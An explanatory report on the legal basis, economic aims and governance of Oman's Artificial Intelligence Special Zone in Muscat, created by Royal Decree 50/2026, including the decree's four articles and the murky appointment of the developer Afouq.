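# Oman's Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat

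## What did Oman's decree of April 2026 create?

The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone is a special economic zone in Muscat Governorate, the region around Oman's capital. Sultan Haitham bin Tarik issued the four-article decree that founded it, *Royal Decree 50/2026 Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone* (Sultanate of Oman, 2026), on 30 April 2026. Companies that set up in the zone get the tax, customs and administrative privileges that Oman already offers in its other zones. Little exists yet beyond this legal framework. The zone's site is next to the headquarters of the Civil Aviation Authority, near Muscat International Airport, according to *Strategic airport location for Oman's AI Special Zone* (Prabhu, 2026). An Omani company, Afouq Investment and Development United, describes itself as the developer and operator. In August 2026, it expected to start construction in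 the fourth quarter of 2027.

### A decree under an existing law

A royal decree is a legal act that the Sultan issues and the state publishes in its Official Gazette. Major and routine acts take the same form. In November 2026, a royal decree replaced Oman's entire telecommunications law (Sultanate of Oman, 2026). Less than two weeks later, a decree with the same layout gave Oman's ambassador to Austria the additional role of representing the country at three international organisations (Sultanate of Oman, 2026).

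Royal Decree 50/2026 is a fairly routine decree that applies an existing law to a piece of land and makes no new law on AI. The existing law is the Law of Special Economic Zones and Free Zones (the Zones Law), which the Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025) brought in a year earlier, in April 2025. The Sultan issued the Zones Law "after presentation to Majlis Oman", the country's two-chamber council. The preamble of the AI decree mentions no such presentation. It refers only to the Basic Statute, which is Oman's constitution, to the 2020 decree that founded the authority in charge of zones, and to the Zones Law itself.

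The royal signature was also a standard legal requirement. Article 2 of the Zones Law requires a royal decree to establish any zone, and the decree must set the zone's location, boundaries and privileges. The AI decree has the same preamble, word for word, as two decrees from the year before that have nothing to do with AI. The Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 87/2025 Establishing the Special Economic Zone* (2025) created a zone in the inland governorate of Dhahirah, and the Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 88/2025 Establishing the Special Economic Zone in Rawdah* (2025) created one in Buraimi, on the border with the United Arab Emirates.

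### Special economic zone or free zone?

A special economic zone is a bounded area where businesses get tax, customs and administrative privileges that the rest of the country lacks. In everyday English, a free zone is one sort of special economic zone, but Omani law treats the two as separate categories. The Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 105/2020* (2020) created the Public Authority for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones (OPAZ), which supervises both. OPAZ received a new statute in early 2026 that gives it broader powers, according to its chairman, Qais Mohammed Al Yousef, in Times of Oman's *Unified regulatory framework bolsters business environment in economic and free Zones* (2026).

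OPAZ's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), a commentary on the Zones Law for the general public, explains how a special economic zone differs from a free zone. The definitions at the front of the law don't distinguish them, since they use "zone" for either one. The memorandum describes a special economic zone as something close to a town. It covers a large tract of land with open links to its surroundings, it mixes industry, commerce, tourism, logistics and property development, and people live and work there. A free zone is a small, enclosed work area behind customs gates, where firms store goods, trade and manufacture for foreign markets. Restrictions on housing and consumption keep it from turning into a town.

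Several rules in the Zones Law follow from this picture:

- In a special economic zone the police and customs service opens a customs directorate and a passport office on site.
- Developers in a special economic zone can build homes, offices and shops and sell them freehold to foreigners. The law's definition of real estate development does not extend to free zones.
- A free zone has an "operator", a company or other body that signs a management agreement with OPAZ, proposes the business plan, leases out the land and provides the services. The law defines the word "operator" for free zones only.

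The decree puts the AI Special Zone in the first category, so it is not legally a free zone. Press coverage has not always reflected this. *Oman’s artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell* (2026), an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, called the project "not just another free zone", which implies that it is one.

The slip makes little difference to a company's tax bill. One chapter of the Zones Law, Articles 26 to 41, contains the incentives for both free zones and special economic zones, and they are now largely the same. Until recently, free zones had their own law, from 2002, and the Special Economic Zone at Duqm, on the Arabian Sea coast, had separate rules. OPAZ lists merging the two sets of benefits among its reasons for drafting the new law. The category still matters for customs, housing and the legal position of whoever runs the zone.

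### Article 1: the land and the name

Article 1 establishes the zone "on the area of land specified in accordance with the attached masterplan". The decrees for Dhahirah and Rawdah also name the district where the land lies, but this one names only the governorate, so only the plan shows where in the governorate the zone is. The plan was not public for the first three days. The website that carries the English translation noted that the attachments would become available only with the Gazette on the following Sunday.

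The plan is a single-page map, the last of the decree's three pages in *الجريدة الرسمية* (2026), the Official Gazette of Oman's Ministry of Justice and Legal Affairs. It is dated 30 March 2026, a month before the decree, and has the labels "Block 1", "Block 2" and "Block 3". It has no key to what each block is for and no figure for the area. The printed scale, roughly 1 to 18 million, presumably applies to a small locator map on the same sheet. It cannot apply to the close-up of the site, because the whole zone would then be smaller than a full stop.

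The coordinates are more useful. They put the site within a few kilometres of Muscat International Airport, which fits Prabhu's report, and they give a rough upper limit on its size. Two grid lines, 500 metres apart, cross the map in one direction, and only one crosses it in the other. If the spacing is the same both ways, the map covers less than 1.5 kilometres by 1 kilometre, so the three blocks together cover less than 1.5 square kilometres.

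The plot is very small for this category of zone. In Dhahirah, OPAZ intends to develop 20 square kilometres in the first phase alone, according to MEED's *Indian firm wins Oman's Al-Dhahirah economic zone deal* (2026). A plot of this size beside an airport looks more like a business park than the integrated city described in OPAZ's memorandum. The Zones Law sets no minimum area, though, so the mismatch has no legal effect.

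Article 1 also names the zone, and the name circulates in two English versions. The translation of the decree uses "Artificial Intelligence Special Zone", as does the Oman Observer's same-day report, *Royal Decree establishes AI economic zone in Muscat* (2026). Muscat Daily's *Special Artificial Intelligence Zone to arrive in Muscat* (2026), which the news site Zawya republished, gives "Special Artificial Intelligence Zone" as the official name. Both are defensible translations of the same Arabic name, *mintaqat al-dhaka' al-istina'i al-khassa*, in which the final adjective, "special", is feminine and so modifies "zone", not "intelligence".

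### Article 2: who chooses the manager

Under Article 2, OPAZ's board of directors appoints "the person to manage, operate, and develop" the zone, in coordination with the Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology (MTCIT). The Arabic term translated as "person" is closer to "whoever", so the operator could be a company, a state body or OPAZ itself.

The article gives the board wide discretion. It does not require a tender or set qualifications for the job, a contract length or a deadline for choosing. MTCIT's role is also unclear. The sentence could mean that the ministry has a say only in the appointment, which is how Muscat Daily read it, or that whoever is appointed must run the zone in coordination with the ministry. The first reading is more natural, but the second would give MTCIT a lasting role, and nothing else in the decree clarifies which is correct.

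The choice of category creates a second difficulty. The Zones Law lists the rights and duties of a free zone's operator, including the right to lease out land and to mortgage its own right to use it, but there is no such list for a special economic zone. Whatever powers the manager of the AI Special Zone has must therefore come mostly from its appointment and from any contract with OPAZ.

### Article 3: the incentives

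Article 3 grants "projects established in" the zone the incentives, advantages, exemptions and facilities of the Zones Law, chiefly a long income tax holiday and relief from customs duty. OPAZ's memorandum uses "project" where the English translation of the law uses "enterprise", meaning a business licensed to set up in a zone, so "projects" probably has the same meaning here.

According to OPAZ's memorandum, Article 2 of the Zones Law was meant to let the government add benefits in a founding decree to suit a particular zone. The Sultan's AI decree adds none. A company therefore gets the same terms in Muscat as it would in Dhahirah, whether or not it works in AI, at least on the face of the Zones Law, which governs both zones.

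The Council of Ministers can grant extra benefits to individual "strategic" projects on a proposal from OPAZ's board, and the general threshold for that status is an investment of RO10 million (about $26 million), according to Al Maashani (2026), in *RO10 million threshold for strategic projects*.

A gap in the decree's wording may affect the zone's manager. Under the Zones Law, a founding decree should set out the privileges of "both the operator and the enterprises", but Article 3 covers only projects. The law exempts "the enterprise and the operator" from income tax, but it defines an operator as one that runs a free zone. Read literally, the law would exempt the company that runs the AI Special Zone only if it also held a licence as an enterprise there. OPAZ may well read the law more generously.

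For its first few months, the zone offered investors incentives without the final rules for claiming them. The Zones Law leaves many details to an Executive Regulation, including the conditions for a licence and for a longer tax holiday. OPAZ's chairman had a year from 7 April 2025 to issue it, but the deadline had passed when the Sultan signed the AI decree, and the regulation, OPAZ Decision 81/2026, appeared only in September. Until then, the older rules stayed in force wherever they did not conflict with the Zones Law.

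### Article 4: entry into force

The zone has existed in law since Monday 4 May 2026, when the decree took effect. Oman's Ministry of Justice and Legal Affairs had published the decree the day before, in issue 1646 of the Gazette (pages 5 to 7).

### What is missing from the text

The four articles name no operator and include no budget, deadline or list of permitted activities. They also contain no rules about AI, which they mention only in the zone's name.

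The missing list of activities is probably the most important of these. The decree does not reserve the land for AI companies or define what an AI company is. Since Article 3 attaches the incentives to any project established in the zone, applicants can only be screened at the licensing stage, which OPAZ controls under the Zones Law. Under the decree, OPAZ could admit only data centres and software firms, or it could admit a hotel. The missing deadline is less unusual, but it leaves the zone as a whole with no penalty for delay, whereas an enterprise that fails to start work on its approved timetable loses its licence unless OPAZ grants it more time.

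Under Article 2 of the Zones Law, all Omani legislation applies inside a zone except where the Zones Law or the founding decree makes a special provision. The AI decree makes none on data, liability, the testing of AI systems or anything similar, so it did not create a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. The Oman Observer's opinion piece called the zone a "controlled environment" for building AI, which may describe a hope for the zone, but the decree contains no controls of its own.

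The decree gave the AI Special Zone a location and a standard package of benefits, and left OPAZ to decide most of the rest. It did not give the zone a separate legal framework like that of Oman's International Financial Centre. EY's *Oman establishes International Financial Centre* (2026) reports that the Sultan founded the centre in January 2026 as an independent legal and financial entity. By November the centre had its own laws on employment, regulation, courts and a top-up tax, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Royal Decrees* (2026).

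The decree gives one reason for creating the zone, "in pursuance of public interest", and the decrees for Dhahirah and Rawdah use the same phrase. *Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat to drive digital economy* (2026), published in the Oman Observer a day after the decree, listed more specific aims, such as faster innovation projects, a stronger knowledge economy and the diversification goals of the national five-year plan for 2026–2030.

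## Why did Oman want a zone for AI?

Oman's government wants the economy to depend less on oil and gas, and it has chosen digital technology as one of the industries to grow in their place. Non-oil activities made up 68.9% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, according to the Oman Observer's *Non-oil sectors make up 68.9% of Oman's GDP* (2026). That figure uses current prices, so the non-oil share rises when oil gets cheaper. At constant prices, which remove this effect, the Oman Observer gives a non-oil share of 73% for 2024.

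The state depends on oil and gas more than these shares suggest. Oil and gas bring in most of its revenue, and government spending of that money on salaries and construction supports activity classified as non-oil. Oman also can't always pump more oil when it needs to. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) noted that production limits set by OPEC+, an alliance of oil exporters, were still holding back output, while the rest of the economy had grown by 3.5% in the year to the first half of 2025.

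Oman did not create the zone in response to a budget crisis. Its public debt fell from 67.9% of GDP in 2020 to 34.6% in 2025, and it regained an investment-grade credit rating, according to Times of Oman's *Ten indicators in Oman Vision 2040 have met their 2030 targets* (2026).

### Vision 2040 and the Eleventh Plan

Oman Vision 2040 is the country's long-term development strategy, which the government began carrying out in 2021 through a series of five-year plans. The Eleventh Five-Year Development Plan, which the Sultan adopted in *Royal Decree 1/2026*, covers 2026 to 2030.

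The plan has three priority sectors, manufacturing, tourism and the digital economy, according to the Oman Observer's *Why is the 11th Five-Year Development Plan different from previous plans?* Its general targets help to explain why a zone appealed to the government:

- Real GDP should grow by about 4% a year. It grew by an average of 3.2% from 2021 to 2025.
- Foreign direct investment should reach 11% of GDP, according to Oman's Foreign Ministry's *Oman launches five-year Development Plan*. Net inflows in 2025 came to 4.5%.
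- The economy should create about 300,000 direct jobs for Omanis, or 60,000 a year, as Muscat Daily's *Oman’s digital economy hits RO3bn; 11th Plan targets 4% growth* (2026) reported.

Oman is furthest from meeting its investment target, and it usually uses zones to attract investors. The Oman Observer reports that the AI Special Zone brought the number of zones and industrial cities under OPAZ to 24, with RO22.4 billion (about $58 billion) in committed investment.

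It is less clear whether AI was a good choice of industry. The Ministry of Economy's undersecretary, Nasser Al Maawali, said in a briefing covered by the Oman Observer (2026) that the criteria for priority sectors included comparative advantage, access to export markets and the capacity to create jobs. The Oman Observer's *Oman must accelerate AI economy shift* reported a mixed assessment of Oman's comparative advantage, given in May 2026 by Zaki Khoury, a digital specialist at the World Bank. Khoury rated Oman highly in the Gulf for cybersecurity and regulation, but said that its public sector was less prepared for AI than its neighbours' and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were investing far more. A zone with tax breaks might help with the investment gap but would do little to prepare the public sector.

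The job numbers are modest too. Khoury estimated that adding two percentage points to the digital economy's share of GDP would create 30,000 jobs, a tenth of what the plan calls for.

### How large should the digital economy become?

Oman's main target is for the digital economy to reach 10% of GDP by 2040. In October 2023, an MTCIT official set out a path to that target in the Oman Observer's *Digital economy set to grow to 5% of GDP by 2030* (2023), rising from about 2% at the time to 3% by 2025 and 5% by 2030. Oman is pursuing it through the National Programme for the Digital Economy, which began in 2021 and covers AI along with areas such as e-commerce, cybersecurity and space.

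A lower figure, about 4.2% of GDP, also circulates for the Eleventh Plan period. It may be an average over the plan's five years, which would be consistent with the 5% figure for 2030. If the share rose in a straight line from 3% in 2025 to 5% in 2030, the yearly values would be 3.4%, 3.8%, 4.2%, 4.6% and 5%, which average 4.2%. The plan states several other targets as averages, which makes this explanation plausible, though unconfirmed.

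Meeting Oman's target in rials for the digital economy would still leave it well short of its target as a share of GDP. In April 2026 the minister in charge of MTCIT, Said Al Maawali, told the Shura Council, the elected chamber of Majlis Oman, that the digital economy should grow from RO800 million in 2023 to RO1.5 billion by 2030, according to Times of Oman's *Digital economy contribution to reach OMR 1.5 billion by 2030* (2026). Al Tamimi (2026), in *Private sector generates over half of Oman's GDP*, reports that private output of RO22.4 billion was 54.3% of GDP in 2024, so GDP was about RO41.3 billion. If GDP grows by 4.6% a year at current prices, as the Eleventh Plan intends, it would reach about RO54 billion in 2030. RO1.5 billion would then be only 2.8% of GDP, and a 5% share would require RO2.7 billion.

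### Is the current share 2% or 9%?

Within a single year, officials have given very different figures for the digital economy's share of GDP. Muscat Daily reported activity of about RO800 million in 2024, up 3.4% on 2023, which works out at 1.9% of GDP. (The minister also gave RO800 million for 2023, but with growth of only 3.4%, the two years could both round to that figure.) Khoury's presentation put the share at 2.4% to 2.8%. On 22 October 2026, MTCIT announced that the share had reached 9%, according to Times of Oman's *Second Phase of National Program for Digital Economy launched* (2026).

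Most of this jump must come from a change in measurement. Nine percent of GDP is roughly RO3.7 billion, more than four times the figure for 2024, and the sector's recent growth doesn't suggest a fourfold rise in a year. At the same ceremony, the ministry launched a programme that aims for a contribution of RO1.5 billion, which would mean shrinking the digital economy by more than half if both figures used the same measure.

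The 9% comes from a survey that the National Centre for Statistics and Information ran between May and August 2026. It covered technology and telecoms firms, online sellers, digital platforms and a sample of other businesses. According to Times of Oman's *NCSI to launch digital economy survey 2025 in Oman* (2026), the centre planned to estimate the share for 2025 at current prices under three definitions. Roughly, the basic definition covers the technology sector, the narrow one adds businesses that exist because of digital technology, such as online platforms, and the broad one adds ordinary businesses that rely heavily on it.

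Saudi Arabia's figures show how much the definition matters. Its survey for 2024 put the digital economy at 16% of GDP, of which the core made up 2.7 points, the narrow layer 2.4 and the broad layer 10.9, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Digital Economy Share in Saudi Arabia’s GDP Reaches 16.0%*. Oman's 9% is therefore probably a broad figure, and its older 2% is probably close to the core. In March 2026, Ali Al Shidhani, MTCIT's undersecretary for communications and information technology, had put Oman's share at about 2% and expected it to rise as more accurate data became available, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman digitizes over 2,000 government services in digital economy push*.

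### What growth does the 2040 target require?

The answer depends almost entirely on which starting figure one uses. Suppose that GDP at current prices keeps growing by 4.6% a year until 2040, ten years beyond the period for which the government set that rate. GDP would rise from RO41.3 billion in 2024 to about RO84.7 billion, and a 10% share would be worth about RO8.5 billion. That is 10.6 times the RO800 million of 2024. Growing 10.6-fold in 16 years takes

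$$10.6^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.16,$$

or about 16% a year. The same method gives the other rows below, with the middle of Khoury's range as one starting point.

| Starting point | Years to 2040 | Growth needed per year | Of which faster than GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% of GDP in 2024 | 16 | about 16% | about 11 points |
| 2.6% of GDP in 2025 | 15 | about 14% | about 10 points |
| 9% of GDP in 2025 | 15 | about 5% | under 1 point |

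The target is very ambitious on the older measure, because the sector grew by 3.4% in 2024 and its share of GDP would fall at that pace. On the new measure, Oman has almost met its 2040 target 15 years early, and the digital economy only has to grow slightly faster than the rest of the economy.

Under a broad definition, a bank or shop that moves its business online can raise the digital share, even if it buys all its software abroad. Oman could reach 10% that way without an AI industry of its own, so the target is now a poor test of whether the zone has worked. Output and jobs in the core technology sector would be a better measure.

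### From a national programme to a decree

The zone grew out of a wider AI policy. Oman launched its National Programme for Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Technologies in September 2024, to run through 2026, according to Arab Digital Economy's *Oman launches first artificial intelligence zone, accelerates towards digital economy* (2026). The programme promotes AI use across the economy, trains specialists, supports start-ups and sets rules for responsible use, according to the Oman Observer's *OMAN ADVANCES AI AMBITIONS* (2026). Its best-known products are Mueen, a language model for government offices, and the AI Studio, where public bodies and companies bring problems that AI might solve. The programme also aimed to place Oman in the top 50 of an international index of governments' readiness for AI, and Oman ranked 45th in 2024.

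MTCIT announced the zone on 8 September 2025, at the opening of COMEX, an annual technology fair in Muscat. The ministry announced two other projects that day: the Digital Triangle, a plan for data hubs in three other towns, and the Green AI Alliance, a partnership on sustainable computing. Muscat Daily's *Three landmark projects to drive digital growth* (2025) described the zone as a hub for start-ups and institutions from Oman, the Middle East and Africa. Two days later, the Oman Observer's *Oman's first AI Zone to be global hub for tech start-ups* (2025) reported that Afouq would develop the first phase. The ministry and the developer were promoting the project as a "special economic zone" almost eight months before it legally became one.

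On 12 January 2026 the minister, Said Al Maawali, presented the zone again at a press briefing, this time as one of several flagship AI projects. He said that Oman's AI industry had attracted more than RO65 million in investment, according to the Oman Observer's *AI emerges as key growth segment in Oman* (2026), which also counted 46 specialised AI companies in 2025. Two months later, a ministry report put investment at RO79 million but counted only about 22 AI-focused companies, according to the Oman Observer's *Digital economy contributes RO 800m to Oman’s GDP*. The two counts probably use different definitions, but by either count Oman has too few AI companies to fill a zone, which helps to explain why officials kept stressing that it would attract start-ups from abroad.

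The Sultan signed the decree on 30 April.

### The reasons officials gave

MTCIT and OPAZ have described the zone's purpose slightly differently, with the ministry talking mainly about start-ups. At the COMEX launch, the ministry's acting director general, Seema Al Kaabi, said the zone would help start-ups expand abroad, create skilled jobs and attract technology investment. When the decree came out, the minister again called the zone a hub for AI start-ups and a key pillar of the digital economy programme.

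OPAZ's emphasis was more industrial. Its chairman, Qais Al Yousef, called the zone a "qualitative leap" towards a digital economy, and the Oman Observer's report of the announcement lists semiconductors and robotics among the industries the zone should host, with links between supply chains. These purposes can coexist, but a software start-up needs desks, customers and capital, while a chip or robot maker may need laboratories, production space and large amounts of electricity.

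In both accounts, Oman wants to produce technology and not just import it. Al Kaabi spoke of "localising modern technologies" in September 2025, and the minister used almost the same phrase in January. Arab Digital Economy, a website that draws on ministry material, says more directly that Oman is changing from a consumer of technology into a producer and exporter. It also reports that the ministry wants local factories to supply more servers and cloud equipment, so that Oman relies less on foreign suppliers.

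The plan to attract foreign companies only partly serves this aim. Foreign direct investment made up about 70% of the RO1.2 billion invested in Oman's information technology sector over five years, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman’s digital economy investments reach RO 1.2 bn* (2026). A foreign company that opens an office in Muscat adds to output and may train Omanis, but it can keep its patents, research and most of its profits in its home country. Whether Oman becomes a producer depends on what these companies do there, and officials have not said how much research or production they expect.

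### Which of these aims are binding?

The Eleventh Plan's objectives have legal standing because the Sultan adopted them by decree, but targets for growth or foreign investment depend on decisions the government doesn't control. The only firm commitments for the zone are the few in its founding decree, and none of them obliges anyone to create jobs, host start-ups or develop technology in Oman.

OPAZ may fill some of this gap. By May 2026 it had begun work on a roadmap for the zone that would include performance indicators. If OPAZ publishes the indicators, outsiders could use them to check whether the zone is meeting its general aims.

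The second phase of the digital economy programme, which runs from 2026 to 2030, targets RO300 million in technology investment and 3,000 direct jobs a year. The jobs would be 5% of the plan's annual target. The zone could provide a third of the investment, since Afouq and its Egyptian partner, Prime Group, projected about RO100 million for the zone's first phase alone. In October 2026, Al Shidhani listed "developing a specialized zone" for AI start-ups among the ministry's achievements, although the developer's schedule put the start of construction a year away.

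## Who runs the zone?

OPAZ chooses the zone's manager and supervises it, and MTCIT gives technical advice. The manager builds the zone and runs it from day to day. Afouq says it is the manager, and nearly everything known about its appointment comes from its own statements. OPAZ does not appear to have announced the choice or published a contract.

### OPAZ's powers

OPAZ works under a new statute, which the Sultan issued in Royal Decree 39/2026 on 1 March 2026, two months before he created the zone. It took effect on 9 March, the day after its publication, going by the dates in the English version from Decree (2026), a website that translates Omani legislation. The full Arabic text is in the Official Gazette's *مرسوم سلطاني رقم 39/2026* (2026). It shows who has to agree to a deal like Afouq's:

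- OPAZ's board approves any lease or usufruct of state land in a zone and sets the price, with the consent of the Ministry of Finance. (A usufruct is a right to use land and profit from it for a period without owning it.)
- The board must also approve any concession agreement before OPAZ enters into it.
- The chairman signs the contracts. After consulting the board, the chairman can also give a project the exclusive right to carry on a particular activity in a zone for a limited time.

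OPAZ's role continues after the signing. The statute makes it responsible for overseeing the "operating entities" in all its zones and the companies that work there. Because OPAZ also licenses every business in the zone, Afouq can look for tenants and negotiate with them but can't admit one by itself.

The statute also exempts OPAZ from Oman's Tender Law, so that law didn't require OPAZ to hold a competition for the zone's manager in May 2026, when Afouq announced its licence. Afouq first got the job in September 2025, before the statute existed, but OPAZ may have had a similar exemption under its earlier rules.

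### How much say does MTCIT have?

The ministry presented the zone to the public but has little formal power over it. At the launch in September 2025, the ministry's acting director general, Seema Al Kaabi, said OPAZ would regulate and supervise the zone while the ministry acted as a "technical partner", according to the Oman Observer. Semafor's *Investors back Oman’s AI economic zone* (2025) described the ministry as an adviser.

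A technical partner would presumably stay involved after the manager's appointment. This fits the broader reading of Article 2 of the AI decree, in which the manager has to keep coordinating with the ministry (MTCIT). The Oman Observer has written that OPAZ and the ministry will "jointly supervise" the zone, but even on that reading, the decree gives the ministry no supervisory powers.

The ministry may not have a vote on OPAZ's board either. OPAZ's list of board members (2026), last updated on 29 April, the day before the decree, has eight names. They include officials from the police, the finance, economy and energy ministries and the sovereign wealth fund. None is listed with a post at MTCIT, though two are listed without any post. The list may also be slightly out of date, since it includes Nasser Al Harthy, and OPAZ's *Duqm Magazine* (2026) suggests that the board had already thanked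 him as a departing member. The decree has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the board and the ministry over a manager, but the board has the power to appoint the manager.

### How Afouq got the job

Afouq is a real estate and investment firm based in Muscat, with a presence in Saudi Arabia and Yemen, according to the Oman Observer's *First Omani investor announced for AI Special Economic Zone* (2026). Its chairperson is Siham Al Harthy.

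The company's role became public on 8 September 2025, the day of the launch, in a joint statement with Prime Group, which Semafor calls an Egyptian conglomerate. The statement, which appears in FinTech Gate's *Afouq Oman and Egypt’s Prime Group Launch First AI & Advanced Tech* (2025), described the two companies as a "strategic alliance" launching the zone in partnership with MTCIT. Al Harthy thanked the ministry for its trust. The statement did not mention OPAZ.

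It is therefore unclear who picked Afouq. The Oman Observer reported that Afouq "has been entrusted" with a first phase of 100,000 square metres, without saying by whom. Al Harthy's thanks suggest that the ministry did, but the decree later gave the decision to OPAZ's board. Prime Group's chief executive, Mahmoud Farrag, mentioned "the signing of the agreement" without naming the parties, so it could have been a contract with the government or only a partnership between the two companies.

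Muscat Daily gave a different account of the selection the same day, reporting that OPAZ would manage the zone, "with global implementers selected through public tender". By then, the ministry had already launched the zone with an Omani developer. Both reports could be true if "implementers" meant building contractors, or developers for later phases. The plan could also have changed. Neither OPAZ nor the ministry appears to have published a tender notice, a list of bidders or an award, so there is no public evidence that Afouq competed for the role.

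Ali Al Sunaidy was still chairing OPAZ's board at its last meeting of 2025. Qais Al Yousef became chairman on 12 January 2026, under a royal decree translated by Decree (2026). Afouq remained part of the project.

Afouq then announced that it had a licence to "develop, operate and manage" a plot of roughly 105,000 square metres. The Oman Observer reported that the company posted the news on a Monday, which must have been 4 May, the day the AI decree took effect. OPAZ's board only gained its power to appoint a manager under Article 2 that day. It is much more likely that OPAZ had settled the matter in advance and Afouq waited for the decree than that the board acted within hours. A formal board decision dated 4 May or later would remove any doubt about the appointment, but OPAZ does not seem to have published one.

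### All of the zone or part of it?

Reports disagree on whether Afouq runs the whole zone. Reporting in September 2025 described its 100,000 square metres as the first phase of a larger development. In May 2026, the Oman Observer called the 105,000 square metres "a section" of the zone. In August 2026, the newspaper's *Oman’s first AI SEZ to attract RO 106 million* described Afouq without qualification as the zone's developer and operator, and gave the area of the entire zone as about 104,000 square metres, in three phases.

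These are probably three measurements of the same plot. If so, either the zone has shrunk to what used to be its first phase, or the August report described Afouq's share as if it were the whole zone. The map attached to the decree shows three blocks but doesn't settle which explanation is right. The blocks could be Afouq's three phases, or Afouq could hold just one of them, leaving room for a second developer.

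### What Afouq and Prime Group have built before

Neither company has publicly cited a comparable project. Farrag said Prime Group had developed and managed major projects in Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and other countries in Asia and Africa, but named none in the joint statement or in *Oman partners with Egypt’s Prime Group to launch 1st AI zone* (Moneim, 2025). The Oman Observer's reports on Afouq list its markets and plans, but no zone, technology park or data centre that it has finished.

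Afouq may still be suited to the work, since much of the manager's job is property development. The company has to provide infrastructure, run the site and bring in tenants. Al Kaabi also made it responsible for promoting the zone and for social programmes. A property company could do most of this and hire specialists for laboratories or a data centre. Persuading foreign technology firms to come would be harder, and Prime Group's claimed network of companies, research centres and start-up accelerators was supposed to help.

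Prime Group may no longer be involved. The Oman Observer mentioned it in May 2026 only as background from the previous September, and the August report left it out. Al Harthy said in August that Afouq was considering partnerships with local and international funds and firms. Neither company appears to have announced an end to the alliance, so Prime Group could be a partner, an investor or neither.

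### What is public about the deal?

OPAZ has published far more about a similar deal at Al Rawdah, the special economic zone in Buraimi (called Rawdah in the English version of its founding decree). On 26 May 2025, OPAZ signed an agreement with Mahdah Development Company, an Omani-Emirati partnership. DP World, the Dubai ports group, represented the partnership at the ceremony. OPAZ's *Agreement Signed to Develop and Operate the First Phase of Al-Rawdah* (2025) lists the signatories and main terms.

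| | Al Rawdah, first phase | AI Special Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and operator | Mahdah Development Company | Afouq |
| Who announced the deal | OPAZ | Afouq |
| Area | 14 km² | about 0.1 km² |
| Right to the land | 50-year usufruct | not public |
| Room to expand | to 25 km² in a second phase | not public |
| Developer's duties | roads, water, sewage, masterplan, environmental studies | infrastructure, operations, promotion |
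| Payment to the state | not public | not public |
| Penalties for delay | not public | not public |

OPAZ had good reasons to publicise the Al Rawdah agreement. The area is more than 130 times as large as Afouq's plot, and the crown prince of Dubai attended the signing. A smaller deal would get less attention, but OPAZ could easily have published a short notice confirming Afouq's name and the length of its contract.

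OPAZ doesn't seem to have announced who would run the zone in the weeks when such a notice was most likely. The latest news list on the website of OPAZ (2026) had no items between 28 April and 16 May. The July issue of the quarterly magazine from OPAZ (2026) reprinted the AI decree in its opening pages without a note on who would run the zone. Decree's *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026), a legal commentary written the week after the decree, cites only "news outlets" for Afouq's appointment.

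Afouq's licence appears to be genuine. The company has described itself as the developer in a national newspaper for over a year, and MTCIT launched the project with it. But the licence's terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how long Afouq will control the land, what it pays for it or what happens if it doesn't build.

Under Article 3 of OPAZ's statute, anyone with an interest in the matter can ask, for a fee, to see OPAZ's documents and records on a zone or the companies working there. A prospective tenant could reasonably claim such an interest, but a journalist might not be able to. OPAZ can refuse if disclosure would harm the zone, the companies, investors or the public interest, but it has to give reasons.

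### Is Afouq the first private operator?

When Afouq announced its licence, Al Harthy said it had become "the first private sector operator of a special economic zone in this vital field". That claim is limited to AI, and Oman has no other AI zone, so any private company that got the job would have been the first.

The claim is much weaker without those words. Mahdah signed to develop and operate the first phase of Al Rawdah, another special economic zone, almost a year before Afouq announced its licence. Afouq could reply that Mahdah isn't fully private, because DP World belongs to the government of Dubai. That would make Afouq the first operator without a state-owned partner, which is a narrower achievement than the "qualitative shift" towards the private sector that Al Harthy described.

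OPAZ's order of events in Muscat wasn't unusual. At Al Rawdah, it also signed with Mahdah before the Sultan issued the zone's founding decree later in 2025. Construction didn't immediately follow the deal there either. In January 2026, OPAZ and DP World were still discussing the roadmap for the first phase, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Oman and DP World accelerate plans for Al Rawdah Special Economic Zone*.

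### Is Afouq legally an "operator"?

Afouq calls itself an operator, which the Zones Law defines for free zones only. Decree's commentary states that the law requires the zone to have an operator, without accounting for this limit. It also states that the operator must be a company, but the definition allows other entities too.

The word could reasonably be read more broadly. The law's definitions apply "unless the context requires otherwise". Article 2 provides for the founding decree of any zone, of either kind, to set out the operator's privileges. The new OPAZ statute refers to operating entities in all the zones OPAZ supervises.

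The law's detailed rules for operators, however, are all in its chapter on free zones. Article 8, which lets foreigners own all of an operator's capital, is among the provisions common to both kinds of zone, where a broad meaning of "operator" would be most natural. Yet OPAZ's *Explanatory Memorandum of the provisions of the Special Economic Zones* (2025) interprets the word even there as the operator of a free zone. A court or ministry might accept the broad reading for the income tax exemption in Article 27, but it would be much harder to accept for Article 24, which lists the powers of "the operator of the free zone".

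Afouq's rights over the land have to come from its agreement with OPAZ, not from the law. If the agreement gives Afouq a usufruct, the company would have much of what it needs, since OPAZ's memorandum describes a usufruct as a right that an investor can sell or mortgage. An ordinary lease would give it weaker rights.

Tenants also have less protection than they would in a free zone, where OPAZ's chairman decides how much businesses pay the operator and OPAZ reports on the zone's performance to the Council of Ministers every year. The law has no matching rules for special economic zones, so any limit on Afouq's charges would have to come from its contract or from OPAZ's regulations.

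Afouq could avoid some of these problems by holding a licence as an "enterprise". It would then qualify for the tax exemption unless its activity was on the list of exclusions, which includes construction companies. It would also be difficult to remove, because OPAZ would have to warn it, hear its side and give it time to fix a violation before cancelling its licence, and could end its usufruct only in cases set by law or through a court.

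The law's other category, "real estate developer", looks closer to Afouq's usual business. But Article 27 doesn't mention real estate developers, so a licence in that category alone would not give Afouq the income tax exemption.

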